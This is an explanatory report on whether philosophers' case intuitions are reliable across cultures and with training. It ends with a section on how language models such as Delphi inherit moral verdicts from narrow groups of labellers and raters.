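Disagreement over some cases does not show that people disagree over most. Machery defends generalizing from the tested cases by arguing that they are typical and that philosophers model new ones on them. He also thinks that philosophers' cases tend to have features that disturb judgment. Many describe unusual situations, or separate things that normally go together, such as truth and a reliable source. Irrelevant details in the story can also sway people. In a post on *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, he concludes that we will never know, for example, whether physicalism (the view that everything is physical) is true, and that philosophers should set most such questions aside.

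Hawke and Schoonen test this against a modern Gettier case. Paul Jones's wife Mary is late home, so he phones University Hospital and learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. He concludes that his wife is in hospital. The patient is a stranger with the same name, but Paul's wife is in a different hospital after a heart attack, so his belief is true.

This unusual case is made up of ordinary parts. Paul's information was about someone else, so the phone call did not give him knowledge about his wife, wherever she was. People make judgments like this all the time. If Ann asks Bob whether Carol eats meat, and Bob answers about a different Carol, Ann has not learned what her Carol eats. The rest of the story adds only that Paul's belief happened to be true.

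People in different countries also largely agree about Paul's case. Machery's team found that 86% of participants in the United States, 88% in India, 91% in Japan and 95% in Brazil denied that Paul knew. Details still matter. In another study, 85% denied knowledge in Paul's case, but only 63% did so for someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. If people judged one of these two stories at random, 74% would give the usual Gettier verdict, which is well above 50%. The stories also differ in more than wording, because the hospital was normally a good source and the clock was not.

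Machery compares his advice to avoiding a brand of eggs after some of them turn out to carry *Salmonella*. Hawke and Schoonen prefer a comparison with a 2017 scare in the Netherlands, when an insecticide contaminated eggs. Each egg had a printed number, so the authorities could publish the suspect numbers and people could go on eating the other eggs. Philosophical cases have no such numbers, but surveys can help identify which cases are suspect.

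Symons gives a further reason to think that poor performance on strange cases may show little about judgment elsewhere. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason found that people do badly at simple logical inferences when the task is artificial, yet people generally reason well in familiar settings.

### What if everyone is wrong together?

The reliability calculation sets a maximum on the share of answers that can be right, but no minimum. When 80% of one group and 65% of another say yes, and the answer is no, only 27.5% of the answers are right. If everyone says yes, either all of them are right or none are. Restrictionists can therefore point out that agreement doesn't prove an intuition true, because all humans might share a bias.

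Hawke and Schoonen reply that we normally trust ordinary judgment until we have a specific reason not to. If people in many countries agree about Paul and his wife, the simplest explanation is that they are right. Someone who suspects a shared illusion should explain what produces it.

That demand is fair, though researchers can sometimes spot a shared mistake without knowing its cause. For example, people in several countries were readier to accept that secret laws exist than that they could exist, which is a logical error because anything that exists must be possible. Most philosophical cases cannot be checked this way, so agreement is some evidence of truth, but ten countries that share a bias provide little more evidence than one.

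An argument from universal bias would also differ from the restrictionists' original argument, which relied on variation in intuitions. A bias that everyone shares does not cause such variation.

### Are moral intuitions different?

All of this assumes that a question has one correct answer. Moral relativists, who think an act is right or wrong only relative to the standards of a person or society, may deny this for moral questions. If 80% of one society and 30% of another call an act wrong, it may be wrong by the first society's standards but not the second's. Up to 75% of people can then be right, by the same calculation as for two groups who use a word differently.

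Most lower-class participants in Recife said that harmless offences, such as eating a dead pet, were wrong everywhere. A relativist who thinks that each society's rules bind only its own members can accept that two societies disagree without calling either one wrong, but she has to say that these participants were mistaken to condemn a country with different customs. A relativist who thinks that wrongness depends on the standards of whoever is judging avoids this problem, but can't treat the participants' verdict as evidence for a theory that is meant to hold for everyone.

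Expressivists think moral judgments express attitudes such as disapproval rather than describe facts. Two people's attitudes can clash without either being false, just as one person can want the window open and another want it shut. On the simplest version of this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of moral verdicts are true, so the unreliability argument does not apply. But the British philosopher Simon Blackburn argued that expressivists can still call a moral opinion mistaken. If so, they can also worry that their own attitudes come from an upbringing they would not endorse on reflection.

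Similar doubts arise outside ethics. *The Reliability of Case Judgments*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that if people's verdicts about a case remain unstable whatever anyone does, there is probably no fact about whether the case is an example of knowledge, for example. Nobody would then have judged badly, but the case would be useless for testing a theory, so in practice restrictionists would get much of what they wanted.

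### Which intuitions are in trouble?

Knobe (2021) recalls that the early studies led philosophers to ask what would follow if intuitions were unstable. In the 2001 car story, 26% of Western and 57% of East Asian students said that Bob knows. If only one answer is correct and the two groups are the same size, at most 58.5% of the students could be right. But later studies did not reproduce this reversal or most of the reported gaps between women and men, so some of the early studies are now weaker evidence that intuitions are unstable.

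The table applies the same calculation to results that rest on better evidence, treating the groups compared as equal in size.

| Verdict | Share who gave it | Most answers that can be right |
|---|---|---|
| Paul does not know that his wife is in hospital | 86% to 95% in four countries | 90% |
| Divert the trolley | 81% on average in 42 countries | 81% |
| "Gödel" refers to the thief | 55% of Westerners, 36% of East Asians | 54.5% |
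| Bill, in a determined universe, acted freely | 47% of people in 20 countries | 53% |
| Harmless offences are wrong everywhere | 70% of lower-class and 26% of higher-class adults in Recife | 52% |
| Push the man off the footbridge | 51% on average in 42 countries | 51% |

The figures for harmless offences combine five stories, so the ceiling for some of them may be higher. They are also the only figures in the table that are low mainly because groups differ. Among higher-class adults alone, the ceiling would be 74%. For the Gödel case, it would be 55% among Westerners alone, so adding East Asians lowers it by half a point. The footbridge and Bill cases divide people almost evenly even before one compares countries.

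These results support only a narrower rule than Machery's advice to suspend judgment about nearly every case. If good evidence shows either that people are closely divided over a case or that large groups reach opposite verdicts on it, and nobody can show which side is wrong, philosophers should not use either verdict as a premise without further argument.

Hawke and Schoonen suggest a different restriction, that philosophers keep using everyday cases and suspend judgment about exotic ones. That would let philosophers keep using Paul's case, but for the other cases in the table, strangeness is not a reliable guide to how much people agree. Hawke and Schoonen list the trolley switch as exotic, and about four in five people agree about it. Stealing a manuscript is not exotic, yet people are divided over what the thief's name refers to.

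The narrower rule still allows philosophers to use many intuitions. In all 42 countries, people were more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man, so philosophers can still ask Thomson's question of why the two cases seem so different. But they will have to argue that pushing him is wrong rather than assume it.

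## Are trained philosophers' intuitions more reliable?

Most participants in the studies described so far had never studied philosophy. Some philosophers therefore argue that these people's mistakes and disagreements are poor evidence about professional philosophers, a reply known as the expertise defence. Timothy Williamson compares philosophers with lawyers, who learn through long practice to apply general concepts to particular cases and to notice the details that matter.

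Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, point out that a defense of philosophers' expertise must show that their intuitions are not only different from other people's but better, meaning less sensitive to things that have no bearing on the truth. The reason for the difference also matters, because if students simply learn which verdict to give, or if those who disagree with the textbook drop out, philosophers will agree with one another whether or not they are right.

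Research on other kinds of expertise gives some reason to doubt that trained philosophers' intuitions are more reliable. Theodore Bach (2019) explains that experts outperform novices in fields like chess and meteorology, where trainees get direct feedback, but generally not in clinical psychiatry or long-term political forecasting, where they don't. Philosophy students never find out whether Smith, in Gettier's thought experiment, knew that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket. Several philosophers have concluded that studying such cases is unlikely to build expertise, though Bach, who defends philosophical expertise, rejects that inference.

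### Does expertise remove bias?

Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, asked whether the link between extraversion and judgments about free will disappears among experts. They measured expertise with a validated test of knowledge about the free will debate rather than by job title. Extraversion still predicted judgments about freedom and responsibility among people who knew the debate well, though their expertise may have weakened the link.

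In 2023, one team reviewing this research knew of no other study that had tested whether a demographic factor affects professional philosophers' verdicts. There is therefore very little direct evidence on whether training removes the cultural differences that prompted the debate.

Most other tests vary how researchers present a case. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of two moral stories affected philosophers as much as it affected other academics. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they looked for a level of expertise that would reduce the effect. They questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

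Each participant judged the trolley switch and either the push or a version with a trapdoor. On average, people rated the switch a point worse on a seven-point scale if they had read the other story first, which made them more likely to give both actions the same rating. Among 99 professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two actions equally when the switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that specialising helps. Thomson's puzzle arises only for people who judge the two cases differently, so the order also affected how many of these ethicists faced it.

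The other test used a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. A second had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. Some participants read the same options described by how many would die, and others read a similar story about a nuclear accident. In the first story they read, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by lives saved, and 79% did when they were described by deaths. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

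This may not be a mistake. David Mandel has suggested that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would be a good reason to prefer the safe programme. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected the second story each person read just as much, but it had less effect there.

They also told half of the participants to think about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce either effect, and neither did familiarity with the cases, a stable prior opinion or self-reported expertise on these issues. The study was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a fairly small difference between philosophers and other academics, though its comparisons among philosophers were less sensitive.

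One of their earlier findings did not replicate. In their 2012 study, the order of the stories also affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. After one order, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% after the other. In the later study, the figures were 59% and 62%.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five presentation effects on moral philosophers and lay people. Overall, presentation influenced both groups. The effect was smaller among the philosophers, but the difference was not significant.

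In one of Horvath and Wiegmann's stories, a man called Carl can lure a shark away from five swimmers, but it will kill a fisherman on the way. Some participants read that Carl's action would result in the swimmers "being saved", and others that it would result in the fisherman "being killed". The wording had a significant effect only on lay people, which Horvath and Wiegmann count as a genuine advantage for philosophers. The evidence for this is weak. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if it is about the same size in both. Wiegmann also acknowledged, in a discussion below the article, that the result for lay people would not survive a correction for multiple comparisons, though he would bet that it would replicate.

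Some of the evidence against philosophers' reliability has also weakened. Tobia and his colleagues reported that philosophers judge an act differently depending on whether the story is about themselves or someone else. Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect of this kind in philosophers or laypeople.

Philosophers have done better than lay people in a few studies. Guido Löhr found that they answered more consistently across different versions of a story about a machine that can give you any experience you like. Samuel Schindler and Pierre Saint-Germier found that people with philosophy PhDs were slightly better at identifying the information that matters in a thought experiment. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* (2020) argues against accepting or rejecting the expertise defence as a whole, and recommends testing it one topic at a time. That seems right, but it makes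 the defence much less appealing because, as Horvath and Wiegmann point out, philosophers cannot tell by reflection alone which of their verdicts are better than a lay person's.

Defenders of philosophers' expertise can still object to the method. Kauppinen argues in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that expertise with thought experiments depends on how a philosopher considers them. If so, a brief online questionnaire may not give philosophers much chance to use it. Reflection did not help in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, which weakens this objection, although 15 seconds of reflection is much less than a seminar allows.

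### What does a philosophy degree change?

Comparing professors with lay people cannot show what training does, because the two groups may have differed before the professors studied philosophy. Prinzing and Vazquez found that philosophers are on average more reflective, more open-minded and better at logical reasoning than other people, but that some of these differences seem to come from who chooses to study philosophy.

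Researchers at the University of Warsaw therefore followed students through their degrees. They gave the same ten cases to philosophy and cognitive science students at the start of each semester and once more after the degree ended. In all, 226 people took part. The researchers combined each answer with the student's confidence in it to make a score from −5 to 5.

The biggest changes came after the first semester, when the philosophy students took epistemology, the study of knowledge. Most had already denied that the character in a Gettier case has knowledge, and they now denied it much more firmly. For the story about a real barn surrounded by fakes, they had tended to say that the character knows he is looking at a barn, but now they tended to agree with the textbooks that he doesn't. The cognitive science students' answers to both cases stayed roughly the same.

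The course covered both cases in detail but did not cover the temperature story about the man with the rewired brain, and the philosophy students' verdicts on that story hardly changed. If they had become better at judging knowledge in general, their verdicts on this story should have changed too. The Warsaw team concluded that the students had probably just adopted the standard verdicts on the cases they studied.

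The results do not rule out some transfer of skill, because the comparison group's answers also changed. On the temperature story, the philosophy students' average fell by only about 0.6 points, but the average of the comparison group, the cognitive science students, rose by about 1.7. Relative to that group, the philosophy students became more sceptical by about as much as they did on the Gettier case. The team had no clear explanation for the cognitive science students' rise, and it may have been chance, but the purpose of a comparison group is to show what would have happened without the course.

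Students in the study whose first answers conflicted with the textbooks were not significantly more likely to have left by the third round. This is evidence against one kind of selection, and against the suggestion that women leave philosophy because their intuitions conflict with their instructors'. However, the philosophy students were already slightly less inclined than the others when they arrived to attribute knowledge in the barn case. The comparison group was also imperfect, because the cognitive science degree included 150 hours of compulsory philosophy.

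In an earlier pair of experiments, Horvath and Wiegmann gave epistemologists new stories with the same structure as the barn case, and even these specialists tended to say that the character had knowledge. So the Warsaw students may have learned a verdict that many of the people who teach it would not reach on a new example. The specialists did better on a story about a coin flip. Only 3.8% of them agreed that a little girl knew the outcome, compared with 33.8% of lay people.

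### Philosophers as an unusual population

Philosophers' intuitions can also differ from those of other people with a similar amount of education. In *Expert or Esoteric?* (2020), Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman compared philosophers with lay people and with academics in other disciplines. Their two studies had 1,174 and 947 participants, according to Stich and Machery.

Lay people and other academics attributed knowledge in some Gettier cases where philosophers did not. They also became much less willing to attribute knowledge when the story mentioned a possible error, while philosophers were less affected. Since the other academics answered like lay people, higher education in general cannot explain the philosophers' answers. But in the Gettier case about Paul and his wife, large majorities in four countries agreed with philosophers.

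Philosophers also report an intuition about practical stakes that other people may not share. In the usual example, a couple who want to make a deposit see long queues at the bank on Friday and consider coming back on Saturday, since the bank was open on a recent Saturday. Many philosophers say that if a late deposit would matter little, the couple know the bank will be open, but if it would be a disaster, they don't. Rose, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, tested for this pattern in 3,530 people across 19 countries and found virtually no effect of stakes. An effect appeared only in Spain, Japan and the United Kingdom, and with 19 comparisons we would expect about one such result by chance.

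Whether stakes affect people's judgements about knowledge depends partly on how the question is asked. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* explains that stakes rarely matter when researchers fix how much evidence a character has and ask whether he knows. Stakes consistently matter when participants say how much evidence he would need, for example how many times a student must proofread an essay before he knows it has no mistakes. Philosophers may therefore have recognised, as other people do, that a person with more to lose should check more carefully, and mistaken this for a fact about knowledge.

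Experts also disagree with one another. In 2012 Edouard Machery reported that philosophers of language were more likely than comparably educated lay people to give Kripke's answer about names, while linguists in fields such as sociolinguistics and historical linguistics were less likely than lay people to give it. Both groups study language professionally, so deferring to experts does not settle whom the name "Gödel" refers to.

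### Refined skill or echo chamber?

Defenders can welcome some of these differences. Leiter Reports' *Is the philosopher’s concept of knowledge an outlier?* (2020) discusses Starmans and Friedman's results and asks what work philosophers would be doing if their concept of knowledge matched the ordinary one. *Not Esoteric, Just Fallible* (2020) argues that the results show at most that philosophical reflection is fallible, and that such reflection can still clarify what knowledge is.

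Even a sudden change in students' intuitions after a lecture could be a real improvement. *Forming Impressions*, a blog post about expertise, compares how physicists and novices see mechanics problems. Two problems with the same pulleys may look alike to a novice and different to a physicist, but the physicist can explain the difference so that the novice sees it too. An epistemology lecturer might likewise help students notice how much the man looking at the barn depends on luck to be right.

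The less flattering explanation is that philosophers belong to an echo chamber. Students hear the standard verdict from a teacher who will grade their essays, and they repeat it and later teach it to others. Agreement among philosophers would then be weak evidence that the verdict is correct, because thousands of them could have inherited one early opinion. Each explanation could be right for different cases.

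| Test | If training refines a skill | If it passes on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| New cases that nobody has taught | Verdicts change on these too | Verdicts change only on taught cases |
| Irrelevant changes in order or wording | Smaller effects on philosophers | Effects of about the same size |
| Questions with answers we can check | Philosophers make fewer mistakes | They make as many as other academics |
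| Lecturers who defend opposite verdicts | Students tend towards one verdict anyway | Students follow their own lecturer |

On the first two tests, the evidence so far mostly favours the echo chamber explanation, with the same reservations about the Warsaw study. The third test has rarely been used. In one study, Daniel Kilov and Caroline Hendy found that philosophers were as prone as other academics to certain errors about what is possible, and that only mathematicians did better. This fits the idea that expertise needs feedback, since mathematicians can find out when they are wrong. But people who are good at such questions may also be more likely to become mathematicians.

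The fourth test would be the most direct. A department could randomly assign students to seminars that defend opposite verdicts on the barn case with equally serious arguments, then question them a year later about new stories with the same structure.

Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe began recruiting philosophers in July 2026 for a five-minute survey that compares philosophers' and non-philosophers' verdicts on thought experiments, according to an announcement by Alexander Max Bauer. They had apparently not published any results by early December. The survey could show where the two groups' verdicts differ, but a single comparison like this cannot show whether training made philosophers' verdicts more accurate.

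## What happens when an AI is trained on one population's verdicts?

Some philosophy students seem to adopt their teachers' verdicts. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also learn verdicts from people, and one model may answer moral questions from users in every country. If the people it learned from come mostly from one population, it may give everyone else that population's answers.

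Human verdicts get into a model in several ways. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, so if most of the writers treat an act as wrong, the model becomes likely to call it wrong. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that mostly English text can skew a model towards WEIRD values. Developers can also train a model on labelled judgments, such as "talking loudly in a library" paired with "it is rude". Or they can ask people to compare two of the model's answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and use its scores to adjust the original model. Finally, developers can write down principles and train the model to follow them. The writers, labellers, raters and developers are different groups of people, and none is a random sample of humanity.

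### Delphi

Delphi, a model designed to predict whether people will call an act good, bad or acceptable, is the clearest case of training on labelled judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). They took these from existing datasets, whose contributors were mostly educated, white Americans doing small paid tasks online. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that, for some of the datasets, all that is known about these workers is that they used Mechanical Turk. The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in late 2021, and users sent it millions of questions in the first few weeks (AI2, 2021).

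Delphi's answers matched the workers' labels on 92.8% of examples outside its training data, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Those examples came from the same collection as the training data, so the test measures how well Delphi predicts the people it learned from, not whether they are right or whether people elsewhere would agree with them.

Delphi often responds sensibly to context. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. When Jiang and her colleagues added details to simple situations, Delphi's answers always moved in the same direction as their participants' answers, and 74.5% also matched the size of the shift. People in different cultures are more likely to share the direction of such a shift than the level of approval, so the direction may be what carries over best from Delphi's training to other populations,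 though the team did not test that. Delphi also learned some patterns too crudely. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that an early version called it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children.

Delphi is only sometimes right about other cultures' norms. It rates a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it rates eating with the left hand as normal in India, where people consider it unclean and offensive.

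Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that Delphi called cleaning a toilet bowl with a national flag "indefensible". The example is close to one of Haidt's stories about harmless offences, which divided adults in Philadelphia by social class. Delphi's one-word answer doesn't indicate that Americans might disagree.

Talat and colleagues object to averaging moral judgments, as well as to the choice of workers. They describe a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a single weight that anyone could check on a scale. Moral judgments have no such check, and their average often reflects the status quo. In some parts of Europe, for example, a majority holds prejudiced views about Roma people, and a model trained on the majority's judgments could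 reproduce that prejudice.

Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi only describes what people think. Its answer "it's wrong" is itself a moral judgment, unlike a poll finding that most Americans disapprove of an act. They think societies form and correct their ethics through argument, but a user cannot argue with the workers behind Delphi's answer or hold anyone responsible for it.

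Jiang and her colleagues reply that research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy has found important similarities between people's moral systems, so it may be possible to teach models what is widely shared. They cite Knobe's conclusion that intuitions are surprisingly stable across groups, and list Stich and Machery among the critics. But Knobe's main point was that the same patterns recur across groups, whereas a label like "wrong" is a verdict on a single case. Jiang and her colleagues also cite the 42-country trolley study, in which countries ranked the cases in the same order but disagreed about whether to push the man.

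Delphi's developers accept that their workers were a narrow group. They say that they do not necessarily endorse the judgments they collected and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. Rewording its answers as descriptions, such as "Most of the Americans we asked would call this wrong," would meet part of Talat's objection, because a user can accept the description while disagreeing with those Americans. Developers would still have to decide whose opinions to describe.

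### When one group supplies nine tenths of the labels

Suppose a company hires nine labellers from group A for every one from group B, asks them whether various acts are acceptable, and labels each act with the majority answer.

| | Group A: yes | Group B: yes | Whole pool: yes | Label | Members of B who disagree with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level difference | 80% | 65% | 78.5% | Yes | 35% |
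| Reversal | 70% | 30% | 66% | Yes | 70% |

The pool figure in the first row is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 65%. The label in that row is "yes", which matches the majority view in both groups. The label in the second row is also "yes", although 70% of group B says no. A model trained on these labels therefore has no data that distinguishes the two acts. If only three randomly chosen people judge each act, about 73% of the acts (0.9³) will have no labeller from group B.

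Hiring more people from group B does not solve this, because no single label can match both majorities when they give opposite verdicts. In the second row, the label stays "yes" until B makes up half of the pool, when the vote is tied. Beyond that point the label becomes "no", and 70% of group A disagrees with it.

The company could instead keep every answer. If a share *f* of labellers says yes and the model gives "yes" a probability *q*, a standard training method gives it an average penalty of

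−*f* log *q* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *q* = *f*. A model trained on the individual answers in the second row would therefore learn to give "yes" a probability of 66%. If the company trains it on the majority label, *f* is in effect 1, and the model learns to answer "yes" with near certainty.

Even the full set of answers can hide a reversal between groups if nobody records which group each person belongs to. The 66% could also mean that about two thirds of each group says yes. Developers need that record and enough people from the smaller group. With 100 people from group B, the estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

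Labels also leave out people's reasons. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) found that people in every language group rated virtue highly as a guide to moral choices, but that Spanish speakers also emphasised collective well-being and Russian speakers emphasised duty. Two people with different principles may give the same label to one act and disagree about another. A model trained only on the label they share gets no evidence about which principle to apply to new cases.

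Training on preference ratings can exaggerate agreement among raters too. If 66% of raters prefer one answer, the model that scores answers learns to score it somewhat higher than the alternative. Further training then pushes the model that writes answers towards the higher-scoring one, and it may come to give that answer almost every time.

### Whose verdicts do models reproduce?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) found large mismatches between language models' answers and those of the American public in opinion polls. *Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023) found that a GPT model's answers to an international survey resembled local people's answers less in countries that were culturally further from the United States. Developers have since replaced those models many times.

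In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) tested 20 models released between 2020 and 2025. They asked each model to recall a country's norms on a topic, reason about whether people there would find the behaviour acceptable, and give a score from −1 to 1. They compared the scores with the World Values Survey, which had asked people in 55 countries about 19 moral topics. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a correlation of 0.90 with the survey. The average correlation across all models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones. Squaring these averages shows that the models' scores accounted for about 67% of the variation in the West and 37% elsewhere.

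However, a correlation can hide a constant error. A model that overstated every country's permissiveness by the same amount would still get a perfect score. The test also measures whether a model can describe opinion in, say, Indonesia, not what verdict it gives an Indonesian user who asks for advice.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) asked 19 models for their own verdicts on Moral Machine dilemmas in more than 100 languages and compared the answers with 40 million human responses. Most of the models did not match people's preferences closely. The match was about as good in languages with little training text as in those with a lot, so a shortage of text does not explain the mismatch.

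*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for English. Models made different moral judgments in different languages, and their English judgments generally scored best, even when the researchers scored each language against judgments from its own speakers. A model's answer in another language may therefore differ from its English answer because the model works less well in that language, rather than because the answer reflects its speakers' views.

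The skew also depends on the model. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave models a moral values questionnaire in eight languages. GPT-4o-mini's answers were fairly balanced between WEIRD and non-WEIRD languages, while those of Llama 3.1 and MistralNeMo were skewed towards the WEIRD ones. As in studies of people, a translated question may not measure quite the same thing as the original.

Some AI verdicts do not match those of any public that researchers have surveyed. According to *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), models tend to reject harming some people to benefit others, and to endorse equal concern for everyone's welfare, more strongly than ordinary people do. A survey of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries found averages very similar to those from earlier human participants, so the difference between models and people is not limited to one region. A likely reason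 for the difference is that developers train chatbots to avoid endorsing harm, but the comparison does not test this.

### The language of the question and the language of reasoning

A model may judge a story differently in Chinese than in English because it processes the Chinese story differently, or because it writes out its reasoning in Chinese. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the two effects by giving models a dilemma in one language and telling them to reason in the other. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

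The team used 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum, where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 from a Chinese collection. Nine models answered in all four combinations of English and Chinese for the question and the reasoning. For the Reddit dilemmas, switching the language of reasoning changed a model's overall rate of condemnation by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and switching the language of the question changed it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were 6.9 and 3.3. Models were generally more lenient when both the question and the reasoning were in Chinese.

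Switching the language of the question had only half as much effect on the overall rate, but that rate misses changes that cancel out. If ten verdicts change from guilty to innocent and ten others change the opposite way, the overall rate stays the same. Li and his colleagues also counted individual changes. On the Reddit dilemmas, switching the language of the question and switching the language of reasoning changed similar numbers of verdicts. On the Chinese dilemmas, switching the language of the question changed clearly more verdicts in four of the nine models. Reasoning in another language seems to push verdicts in a consistent direction, while the changes from asking in another language partly cancel out.

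The models' priorities remained fairly stable across combinations of languages. When the researchers estimated how strongly considerations such as care, equality and loyalty predicted condemnation in each combination, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.88. The models' judgments differed mostly in severity, which resembles the difference between human groups that share a pattern of judgment but condemn more or less harshly.

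The study covers only English and Chinese, and the method could have influenced the results. The instruction to reason in Chinese could include telling the model it was a native Chinese speaker, which may have encouraged it to role-play. Reasoning in Chinese was also only about a quarter as long as reasoning in English. When the team told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

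Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested a possible cause of such differences in two preregistered studies of six leading models. The hypothesis was that people who live with corrupt or unreliable institutions may write about bribery and tax evasion differently, and that models may learn this from text in those people's languages. The nine languages tested ranged from Danish to Bengali. The 48,128 ratings collected in the first study did not support the hypothesis.

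In the second study, some of the stories hinted at problems with institutions without naming them. Models' ratings differed more between languages for these stories than for stories about private life (p = 0.007). But the main planned comparison was with stories that named the problem, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.086). The differences between languages also did not clearly follow the differences between countries' institutions, and they were small. Among the stories about institutions, the one whose ratings varied most between languages had a standard deviation between languages of only about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

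Powdthavee also cites Haslett and colleagues, who found that leading models, including Chinese ones, give answers in Mandarin that are closer to Western opinion than to Chinese opinion. So asking a model in Mandarin is not a reliable way to find out what Chinese people think.

### Whose judgments should developers use?

The cheapest option is to keep using one population's verdicts when there is good evidence that other populations share the pattern. In the invented figures from the start of this report, 85% of group A and 65% of group B approved of diverting the trolley, and 30% and 20% approved of pushing the man. A pool with nine people from group A for every one from group B would give 83% and 29%. The resulting labels, "yes" for diverting and "no" for pushing, would match most people's verdicts in both groups. But developers need to know in advance which patterns are shared, and researchers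 have tested very few of the situations that people describe to chatbots. If developers had relied on Americans to learn when people call a side effect intentional, they would have predicted the opposite of the Samoan pattern.

Another option is to ask a wider range of people. In the PRISM project (2024), 1,500 people in 75 countries rated chatbot answers. For Collective Constitutional AI (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, which Anthropic then used to train a model. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with. The best argument for such panels is that they give more of the people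 affected a say and can uncover disagreements that developers would not have guessed.

But even a wide panel can include few people from any one country. PRISM averages 20 per country, which gives a margin of error of about 22 points on an evenly split question. Developers also have to combine the answers, and no single label can satisfy groups that give opposite answers. People's ratings may not express their own culture's values either. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), readers compared morals for stories in 14 languages. They consistently preferred morals written by models to those written by people, and cared more about whether a moral fitted the story than about which culture it came from. Panels that rate finished answers may therefore partly reward good writing.

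Developers could also let answers vary with the user or the culture. This clearly makes sense for manners, since a visitor to India needs to know how people there feel about eating with the left hand. For harder questions, *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) warns that pushing models towards a single answer may suppress trade-offs that depend on relationships and culture. The main objection is that a person's country is a poor guide to their opinions. Lower-class adults in Recife and Philadelphia judged harmless offences more like each other than like the students in their own cities. A model that guesses users' morals from their nationality or language will often be wrong. Users may also never find out that others received a different answer.

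Data about countries are also easy to misread. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses Moral Machine scores to check robots controlled by language models. The scores are rescaled so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. On sparing more people rather than fewer, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's score means that it came last among the 117 ranked countries, not that its participants were indifferent to the number of deaths. A designer who missed this could build a robot for Japan that ignores how many people are in danger.

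Finally, developers can rely on principles instead of verdicts. People can read a list of principles and argue about it, which they can't do with 1.7 million labels. Principles can also correct mistakes in what a model has learned. Jiang and her colleagues tried this by combining Delphi with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The combined system was 3.7% more accurate on difficult questions that users had sent in, and 2.0% less accurate on the original kind of example.

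Jiang and her colleagues still prefer to start from verdicts, partly because principles conflict. Lying to protect someone's feelings is kind but dishonest, and a list that contains both kindness and honesty does not settle which matters more. They also point out that people who write principles have to rely heavily on their own values. Starting from verdicts reduces this problem but does not remove it, since the researchers choose which datasets to use and how to combine them.

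Whose verdicts developers should use depends partly on what the system has to do. A chatbot can report that people disagree and explain why, so its developers can use everyone's answers without deciding which are right. A driverless car with failed brakes has to go one way or the other, so somebody has to decide which way it should go.

### When the majority is wrong

A perfectly representative panel would only tell developers what people think now. Talat and colleagues point out that people once used their institutions to defend slavery, and that views about homosexuality have changed greatly within living memory. They expect later generations to find fault with today's judgments too. Roma people are a minority in every European country, so the majority would outvote them even on a panel that represented a country exactly.

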